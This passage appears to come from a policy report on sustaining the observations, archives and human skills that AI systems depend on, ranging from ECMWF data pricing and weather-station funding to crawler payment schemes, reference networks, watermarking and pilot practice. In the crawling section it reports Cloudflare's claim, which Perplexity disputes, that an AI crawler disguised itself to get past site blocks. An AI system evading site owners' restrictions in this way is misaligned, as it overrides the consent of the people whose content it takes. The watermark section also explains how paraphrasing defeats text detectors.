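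### Free data with paid delivery

Until 2025 ECMWF also sold licences to its daily forecasts. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026) puts the total income at about €135 million. It gives both 2008 and 2014 as the starting year, so the average was roughly €7.5 million to €11 million a year. ECMWF's member states decided in 2019 to phase out the charge for data, partly because EU law increasingly called for public bodies to share theirs. The last of the charge ended on 1 October 2025.

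ECMWF now charges for delivery instead. Anyone can download a free selection of forecasts on a 25 km grid, and ECMWF planned to add its 9 km forecasts later in 2026, with a two-hour delay. Anyone may also reuse and republish the rest of the catalogue, but an organisation that wants large amounts of it sent reliably has to pay for one of four levels of service. The cheapest includes support during office hours, while the most expensive lets customers change their orders at any time of day and receive data as soon as each forecast is ready.

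ECMWF expected to lose a lot of customers by making its data free, but every year it lost fewer than it had predicted. In the first six months after the change, fewer than 25 of more than 480 paying organisations left. Many of those that stayed spent what they had saved on a better service.

This is encouraging, but Pidduck and colleagues are current or former ECMWF staff, and they had only six months of results. Contracts usually last a year, so some customers may not yet have had to decide whether to renew. The figures also count customers rather than revenue, so a company that moved from the most expensive service to the cheapest would still count as having stayed.

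AI may make data delivery harder to sell. ECMWF gives away forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, and anyone can run AIFS themselves from a fairly small set of starting conditions. People who do this need much less data delivered, but the analysis that supplies the starting conditions costs as much as before. Pidduck and colleagues say this hasn't yet become a significant problem, though they expect to have to manage it.

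Delivery charges also raise little from the companies that gain most from training data. A developer can download ERA5 once for free and use it for years. Even the old licences wouldn't have raised much from a large technology company, since the maximum data fee was €70,000 before ECMWF cut it to €47,500 in July 2024.

Google trained its models on open public data, but it limits what others can do with the results. It has adopted a restriction that ECMWF gave up. Pidduck and colleagues point out that the terms for Google's experimental WeatherNext forecasts closely follow ECMWF's old licence. Under both, customers can share a product freely only if nobody could recover the original data from it.

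Researchers can ask ECMWF to waive its delivery charges for up to three years at a time. Their project must be non-commercial and publish its results openly, and it cannot involve building a prototype of a service. A start-up would have to pay or use the free data. The free data may be enough for many AI forecasting models, which can work from coarser data than physics-based models need.

Pidduck and colleagues also ask whether it is fair that a few dozen countries pay for data that the whole world uses. But in return, other countries collect many of the observations that ECMWF's forecasts depend on and share them for free.

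### Weather stations in poorer countries

Some countries can't afford to collect those observations. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) requires every country to share a minimum set, called the Global Basic Observing Network. WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of the required observations are missing across 77 of the least developed countries and small island states.

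The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a United Nations fund that began work in July 2022, pays to fill these gaps. It first arranges for an experienced weather service from another country to help identify what is missing and write a plan. An international body such as the World Bank then manages a grant to build or repair stations and train staff. SOFF gives only grants, ties them to results, and covers operation and maintenance (Repnik, 2026, *Innovating ways to support developing countries*). Stations need this continued funding because they stop producing data when the balloons run out or a broken sensor goes unrepaired.

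The work can be slow. In the Solomon Islands, teams had to clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War before they could build. In Rwanda, the number of stations that met the WMO's standard rose from one to four.

A few more observations can improve forecasts considerably where data is scarce. SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) describes ECMWF experiments in which extra observations reduced forecast errors by more than 30 percent in Africa and by up to 20 percent in the Pacific islands. SOFF has asked for further experiments on longer-range forecasts and on AI, so it is too early to say how much the new stations will help AI forecasters.

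By April 2026, 12 donors had pledged $152.5 million, including $29.2 million from Norway, the largest donor, and $13.3 million from the United States. All 12 were governments or public bodies, not AI companies. SOFF had approved $126 million for 23 countries, an average of about $5.5 million each, and wanted another $150 million by 2027. In February 2025 it put off requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia because it was short of money, and it approved them a year later.

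SOFF hopes to get stations built sooner with an "impact bond", in which investors would put up money at the start and donors would repay them over many years. WMO's *World's first impact bond on weather and climate data opens for contributions* (2025) gives a target of $200 million by the end of 2026. Suppose donors promised $20 million a year for ten years. If investors wanted 4 percent interest, they would provide about $162 million straight away, and the other $38 million would go to interest. Donors would still have to promise the full $200 million.

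In *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31*, Pardikar (2026) reports that countries at the November 2026 UN climate conference recognised that support for observing systems was declining and called for more. The call was not a pledge, and some countries are behind on what they already owe. The United States had not paid the WMO its contributions for 2025 and 2026, which came to just over 30 million Swiss francs.

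### A US bill that would protect physics-based forecasting

The US Senate has been considering S. 3923, the *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Reauthorization Act of 2026*. Section 212 promotes AI forecasting and is meant to protect the systems the AI learns from.

The section would give NOAA four years to build training datasets for AI forecasting, using existing reanalyses as far as practicable. NOAA *may* also develop a global AI weather model. But whatever it does with AI, it *shall* continue to support and advance several older activities, including:

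- collecting observations
- developing numerical models
- improving data assimilation

In a US law, "may" gives an agency a choice, while "shall" gives it a duty. An official who closed down NOAA's physics-based modelling because AI was cheaper would break this law.

The protection is weaker than it looks because the section sets no minimum for any of these activities. If NOAA cut its data assimilation team from 100 people to 40, it could argue that it was still supporting data assimilation. A stronger version might require a certain number of balloon launches a day, or a new reanalysis by a fixed date.

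The bill also wouldn't provide any money by itself. It *authorises* $311 million for section 212 in the 2026 budget year and $76 million in each of the next four, or $615 million in total. This permits Congress to spend up to those amounts, but NOAA can't spend anything until Congress also passes an *appropriation*, a separate law that can provide less, or nothing. About half of the $615 million was for the 2026 budget year, which ended on 30 September.

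All this is in the version senators introduced in February 2026, and later versions may differ. Eos (2026) reports that the Senate's commerce committee approved the bill in March, with support from both parties. Skinner reports that the full Senate has passed a weather bill protecting forecasters from hiring freezes, which is probably this one, since S. 3923 contains such a clause. The House would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Unless the House acts within weeks, the bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to start again.

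### Contracts with AI companies

Wikipedia's text is free to copy, so the Wikimedia Foundation, like ECMWF, charges for delivery. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, began in 2021 and gives companies a fast, reliable feed of articles and edits. Google was one of the first customers, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined.

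In the 2023–24 financial year the service brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2 percent of the foundation's revenue. The money helps pay for servers and staff, but none of it goes to editors, who are volunteers. It would help if donations fell short, but it wouldn't by itself replace an editor who left.

Stack Overflow made deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 but didn't publish the price. The programmers who wrote the answers weren't paid. Some tried to delete or deface their posts in protest, and the site suspended their accounts. The company had long posted free copies of its archive on the Internet Archive, but that summer it began asking people to log in and agree not to use the files to train commercial language models. The deals were meant to reward a public archive, but they made it a little less public and gave its contributors another reason to leave.

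News publishers have negotiated larger payments. When News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, its own newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp can spend this on reporting or pass it on to shareholders. A small local paper may get no offer, even if it is the only source on its town council.

A contract can also guarantee the writer a share. In late 2024 the book publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years. Authors could refuse, and those who accepted would get half. This works for books because each has a known author, but it would be much harder for a Wikipedia article that 400 people have edited.

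### Charging crawlers

Most websites are too small to negotiate with an AI company, so some technology firms have tried to automate the process. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. A crawler is a program that collects web pages, and the system works like this:

1. The website's owner sets a price per page and decides which crawlers to charge, block or let in free.
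2. A crawler asks for a page and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature, so that another program can't pretend to be it.
3. If the crawler hasn't offered to pay, Cloudflare replies with "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had hardly ever been used, and the price.
4. The crawler can ask again and agree to that price. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a step.
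5. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the owner.

Charging crawlers per page would not pay for much unless prices were high or crawlers fetched a great many pages. At a tenth of a cent per page, a newspaper would need to sell five million pages a month to cover a reporter who costs $5,000 a month. The price also has little to do with how useful a page is, because an AI company can collect the page once and use it to answer thousands of questions.

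Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, tries to address this. Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. With RSL, the owner adds a line to that file that points to a second file containing machine-readable licence terms. The terms can allow free use, require a credit, or set a price per crawl or for each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Charging for each use in an answer comes closest to the page's real value, but only the AI company knows how often it has used a page, so the owner has to trust its figures or win the right to audit them.

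Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among RSL's first supporters, and by December 2025 its organisers counted more than 1,500 media organisations and other groups. Sellers' support is easy to get, but the standard is of little use unless buyers also adopt it, and no major AI company had agreed to do so at its launch.

RSL also can't stop a crawler that ignores it. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI firms, estimated that 13 percent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 ignored instructions in robots.txt, up from about 3 percent two quarters earlier. In August 2025 Cloudflare tested the AI search company Perplexity by setting up new websites that prohibited all crawlers. Perplexity could still answer questions about their content. Cloudflare said Perplexity had used a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser, which Perplexity disputed. Both TollBit and Cloudflare sell protection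 against crawlers, so they benefit from such findings, but Cloudflare's test is simple enough for others to repeat.

When these systems appeared, Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and for AI Overviews. A website that blocked the crawler to stay out of AI answers would also have disappeared from Google's search results, which few owners could accept.

### Levies and regulators

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work for AI on unfair terms. The next month, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google should let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. A right to refuse would give publishers some bargaining power, but it wouldn't guarantee payment. If most publishers stayed in AI Overviews for fear of losing readers to others that stayed,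 Google would have little reason to pay them.

A government could instead make payment compulsory. That would solve the problem of the ten developers, who would all gain from sharing a source's cost but would each do best by letting the others pay.

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Copyright owners couldn't refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would divide it among the owners. A bill passed by Brazil's Senate in December 2024 would also require AI companies to pay for copyrighted works, but it would let owners refuse.

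A badly designed scheme could hurt small developers. A payment of 2 percent of revenue would cost a company with $1 million in revenue $20,000, which it might be able to afford. A flat fee of $100,000 would take a tenth of that company's revenue but a negligible share of a giant's. However, a fee based on revenue would collect nothing for models that earn none, such as a university's free model or a company's internal one.

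Copyright is also a poor guide to which sources need support. ECMWF allows anyone to train on ERA5, so a levy that compensated copyright owners might give it nothing. Volunteers who post on a forum own what they write, but few would register with a collecting body to claim a few cents. Most of the money would probably go to large publishers with big back catalogues, some of it for old work that will survive without payment. A government could instead put the levy into a public fund that pays for new work, such as weather stations, local reporting or protein structures. Officials would then have to choose what deserved support, which is a particular worry for journalism.

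Companies can also respond to a demand for payment by dropping the source. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so publishers lost readers there and got no money from Meta. An AI company could similarly drop a country's newspapers if it thought its users wouldn't miss them, but it would find the weather dataset ERA5 much harder to give up.

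## How can reference data and human skill be kept sound?

A well-funded source can still supply bad data, because its instruments can drift and a doctor who works with AI every day can lose the ability to work without it. Climate scientists deal with drift by keeping a small network of exceptionally careful measurements, and airlines deal with fading skills by making pilots practise flying by hand. Other fields could copy both methods. Tools for telling human work from AI output are much less dependable than these methods, especially for text.

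### A small network of trusted measurements

Weather balloons once faced a threat much like the one physics-based forecasting faces now. Fujiwara, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Justification for high-ascent attainment for balloon radiosonde soundings* that national weather services began closing balloon stations around the early 1990s, as satellite data became more common. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme, responded by choosing a worldwide subset of stations to preserve. That subset had grown to 170 stations by 2014.

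Being on the list didn't guarantee good measurements. GCOS (2016) found that only about a third of these stations regularly sent balloons to the height set in its guidelines. Many launched only one balloon a day, and remote stations were still at risk of closure.

Even a balloon that flies high enough can give a wrong reading. It carries a radiosonde, a small package of sensors that radios its measurements to the ground. Sunlight warms the temperature sensor by about 0.2°C near the surface and 1°C at 32 km. The manufacturer's software corrects for this, but the method is often secret, and stations rarely keep the raw signal. Without the method or the signal, researchers can't apply a better correction to old flights.

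The GCOS Reference Upper-Air Network (GRUAN), which has operated since 2008, tries to prevent this. Bodeker, Bojinski and colleagues, in *Reference Upper-Air Observations for Climate*, describe its main rules:

- Staff must be able to trace each measurement, through a series of calibrations, to an internationally accepted standard.
- Stations keep the raw data and a full record of the instrument and the launch.
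- One centre processes the data from every station in the same way, and publishes its methods.
- Every reading comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, which scientists check against other kinds of instrument.
- The network reviews each station every year and audits it more fully every three or four years.

The documentation also covers what the scientists don't know. For one common radiosonde, they had two plausible corrections for sunlight and couldn't tell which was better, so they used the average and said so.

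A small network can correct a much larger one because an average settles down quickly as measurements accumulate:

uncertainty of the average difference = s / √n

Here s is the typical scatter between two instruments that measure the same air, and n is the number of comparisons. If the difference between a satellite and a reference balloon typically varies by 1°C from one comparison to the next, 100 comparisons give the average difference with an uncertainty of about 0.1°C. A satellite bias of 0.5°C would then be obvious. Comparing the satellite with ordinary balloons that shared its bias would not reveal it, even with 10,000 balloons.

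The comparisons have to cover the conditions in which people use the satellite, since its bias over Germany may differ from its bias over the Congo. GCOS therefore wants 30 to 40 reference stations and gives priority to the tropics, South America and Africa. It put the cost at $10–30 million a year and hoped to mostly finish by 2025. In November 2024, only 14 stations were fully certified.

There is good evidence that such measurements expose errors. Weather agencies had flown competing radiosondes together for more than half a century, but in 2010 they used GRUAN instruments to measure for the first time how far each radiosonde was from the truth, not just how much the radiosondes differed from each other. One manufacturer then modified its radiosonde. Researchers have also used GRUAN's data and methods to help correct records from 697 ordinary stations. GCOS gives another example, in which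 a satellite instrument reported steadily less water vapour high in the atmosphere from about 2009 than a different set of careful balloon measurements did. None of this evidence measures how much the corrections improve AI forecasts.

The United States has a reference network of ground stations that measure air temperature with three separate sensors, according to NOAA. If one sensor disagrees with the other two, it is probably the faulty one, whereas a disagreement between only two sensors wouldn't show which was wrong. But this design doesn't protect the network from funding cuts. NOAA's *U.S. Climate Reference Network* lists the stations under a laboratory in the agency's research office, which the White House has twice tried to abolish.

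### A trusted core in other fields

Medicine could build a core of this kind from recordings that several doctors read separately, with no AI. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overlap between two doctors' findings gives an estimate of what both missed:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose each doctor finds 20 growths, and 16 of them are found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. Together the doctors found 24, so there is probably one that neither found. If both had learned from the same AI and shared its blind spots, they would agree more often and the formula would underestimate what they missed. The core is useful only while some doctors can still work independently.

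Funders could pay laboratories to determine the structures of a random sample of proteins each year, including some that AI predicts confidently and some unlike any known protein. The results would show where the predictions fail, including on proteins that scientists would not otherwise have chosen to study.

Survey researchers could interview a random sample of people face to face and use the results to check their online panels. This would be expensive, especially since the sample would need about 4,000 people to bring its margin of error down to 1.5 percentage points, the size of the error that AI agents caused in the earlier example.

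### Test data from another source

Testing a model on data withheld from its training catches memorisation. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some families of language models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

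A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose it has 400 questions, and a developer tries 100 versions of a model that would all get 80 percent right in the long run. Luck typically moves each score by about 2 points, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The best of the 100 scores will probably be about 85 percent, so publishing that score would overstate the model's ability by about 5 points. If the versions were closely related, their scores would vary less, but the best score would still be too high. Writing new questions regularly corrects this problem, but it requires people who know the answers.

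Withheld data can't reveal an error they share with the training data, such as a bias present in every year of ERA5, so some test data should come from a different source. Even weather stations aren't fully independent, because the analyses use their readings. A stricter test would exclude a few stations from both the training data and the analyses. The analyses would become slightly worse near those stations, so weather services would have to choose places where other instruments could make up for most of the loss.

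The protein-folding contest CASP combines both protections, because its answers are new and come from experiments.

### Labels and watermarks

To keep AI output out of reference data, people need to know where each item came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines the main ways to establish this for pictures, sound and video. The authors work at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition behind content credentials, the best-known method.

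A camera or AI program that supports content credentials attaches a record of how it made the file, then signs that record with a secret key. Editing software can add later changes to the record. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the file or the record without signing again. The credentials show who signed a file, but they don't show whether a picture's caption is true.

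Few pictures have content credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checks images from websites around the world. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 percent) had credentials by July 2026, and four of those came from IPTC's own site. Two of the 15 failed the check, so a developer who trained only on images with valid credentials would have had 13. One of the two had an expired certificate, and the other had been changed after signing, most likely by a web service that automatically compressed it.

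Websites can also miss existing labels. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. One well-known method for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and nudges the model towards one half. A person who doesn't know the key will pick words from the favoured half about 50 percent of the time. A detector that knows the key calculates:

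z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

- T is the number of words in the text.
- G is the number that came from the favoured half.
- z measures how far G is from what chance would produce.

If 75 of 100 words come from the half of the vocabulary that a watermark favours, the count is 25 above the expected 50. That is 5 standard deviations (z = 5), which would almost never happen by chance. In a 16-word comment with the same proportion, z is 4/2 = 2. About 2 percent of human comments would score at least that high, so a detector strict enough to avoid flagging them would miss the AI comment. If someone rewords the 100-word text until only 55 favoured words remain, z falls to 1. Young and colleagues say that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works less well on short passages. Content credentials don't solve this, because they work only for text in files such as PDFs and Office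 documents.

People can also use these tools to discredit a genuine photograph, by making a trivial change to it with an AI editor so that it carries an AI label. Young and colleagues recommend combining signed records with watermarks that make it possible to recover a record if a website strips it out. They also say that an offline camera needs secure hardware before anyone can fully trust its signature, so part of the cost is buying new cameras.

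### Archives from before generative AI

A simpler approach is to use only material that an archive collected before ChatGPT's release. The archive's date matters because a website's owner can put any date on a page. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website, named after low-background steel, that lists such collections, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022.

Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen. After the first nuclear test in July 1945, the air contained traces of radioactive material, some of which ended up in new steel. These traces could spoil a sensitive radiation detector, though they were harmless in a bridge. Detector makers therefore looked for older steel, some of it from German warships sunk off Scotland in 1919.

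Steel became less contaminated after the main nuclear powers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, because the existing contamination decayed. Cobalt-60, one of the contaminants, has a half-life of about 5.3 years, so about 1 part in 2,700 remains after 60 years. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments. AI text, by contrast, doesn't decay, and people are still adding to it.

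Old text also becomes outdated in a way that old steel doesn't, because it can't describe new things. Robyn Speer, who created wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use different words, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI text had made the web an unreliable record of human language. The existing version is still good evidence of how people wrote up to about 2021, but it can't show how their language has changed since.

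### Practising without the machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise a machine become worse at doing its job themselves. The paper is mainly about factories and power plants, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Physical skills fade without use, and people forget knowledge they rarely need. But the system usually fails in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than average when they are out of practice.

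Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automatic system used to do the job by hand, and the system relies on the skills they learned then. Their successors lack that experience, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people learn such skills by trying things and seeing what happens. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

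Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but training quick reactions requires a realistic one, and nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

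Airlines use both remedies. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, it has also required airline pilots to practise certain tasks by hand in a simulator, such as flying when the airspeed reading is unreliable. Flying by hand during a normal flight requires few extra resources, but simulator sessions take pilots and expensive equipment away from other work. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that accident figures make it hard to tell whether these measures have helped.

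Tests of pilots are more informative. In 2014 Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that practice should include diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls. A weather scientist, for example, could practise diagnosing a faulty satellite from its readings before seeing what the AI had flagged.

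Through a scheme called PERFORMS, doctors who read breast X-rays for Britain's National Health Service are regularly tested on difficult cases with known outcomes and find out how they compare with their colleagues. A hospital could use such tests with the AI switched off to spot a decline in skill early. Doctors can also record their own opinion of a scan before they see the AI's, which gives them practice on every case and produces a label that the AI hasn't influenced.

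That is harder in a colonoscopy, where the AI marks the screen while the doctor is looking. A hospital could switch the AI off for one examination in ten, but some patients would lose the benefit. Suppose AI raises the share of patients with a detected growth from 25 to 30 percent. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 would be examined without AI, and doctors would miss growths in about five of them that they would have found with it. Doctors could avoid this by practicing on recordings, though that wouldn't teach them to steer the camera.

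Occasional practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell were still doing some examinations without AI. To find out how much is enough, researchers could randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided practice, then test them all with the AI off.

### Returning answers to the public

When a coding agent solves a new problem, the solution usually stays in a private record. The agent could instead draft a public post with the error message, the software versions, the fix and a test showing that the fix works. The user would remove anything private and approve the post.

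Forums have reason to be wary of AI-written posts. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within days of ChatGPT's release because too many were wrong and they were too quick to produce. A test that anyone can run would remove many bad answers, but volunteers would still have to check whether each post was useful and new. If an AI agent submitted 1,000 posts a day, checking them at five minutes each would take 83 hours. If it submitted only the 50 that covered something missing from the public record, checking them would take about four hours.

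People can also use ShareLM, a browser extension, to donate whole chatbot conversations to an open collection. This saves them the work of writing a post, but the conversations are harder to search and may contain mistakes that nobody corrected.

AI systems could send hard questions to human experts. In 2023 Stack Overflow announced an AI search tool that would help people draft a question for the community if it couldn't answer theirs. The number of questions on the site kept falling, but that doesn't prove the idea is bad, since most programmers were by then asking chatbots elsewhere. The simulations in which a chatbot and a forum share questions gave better results, but they assume enough experts remain to answer. A company that wanted this to work would probably have to pay some of them.

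### What to protect first

No government or company can protect everything, so it should start with sources whose gaps nobody can ever fill, whose skills take longest to rebuild, and which have no good substitute. These tests give different priorities to the main cases:

| Source | Can someone fill a gap later? | How hard are the skills to rebuild? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather balloons and reference stations | No | Years of training | Only in part, since satellites need them as a check |
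| Data assimilation and reanalysis | Yes, if the observations survive | Many years, across many specialities | Not yet a full one |
| Doctors' unaided judgement | Partly, from stored recordings | Years of training | Few independent checks |
| Protein experiments | Usually | Years of training | Predictions, for some proteins |
| Programming forums | Often, by running the old software | Easy for one person, hard for a community | Manuals, tests and private sessions |

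By this rule, observations come first. Even a short gap can do lasting damage, because some changes in the atmosphere take decades to detect. Bodeker and colleagues cite estimates that detecting a trend in water vapour high in the atmosphere would take at least 12 years of daily measurements in Oklahoma and at least 50 years in the Netherlands. If a station closes for five years and reopens with a different instrument, scientists may be unable to tell a real change in the atmosphere from one caused by the new instrument.

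A later generation could produce a missing reanalysis from stored observations, but only if someone still knew how to run data assimilation. GCOS's *Statement to SBSTA62* (2025) warns that the world is losing "critical expertise" as well as measurements, and calls for backup support so that no single failure can bring down the system. In practice, that means more than one country can pay for the essential stations and more than one team can use their data.

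Cost should also affect the order, and it strengthens the case for reference stations. The upper estimate of GRUAN's worldwide cost, $30 million a year, is about half a percent of NOAA's 2026 budget.
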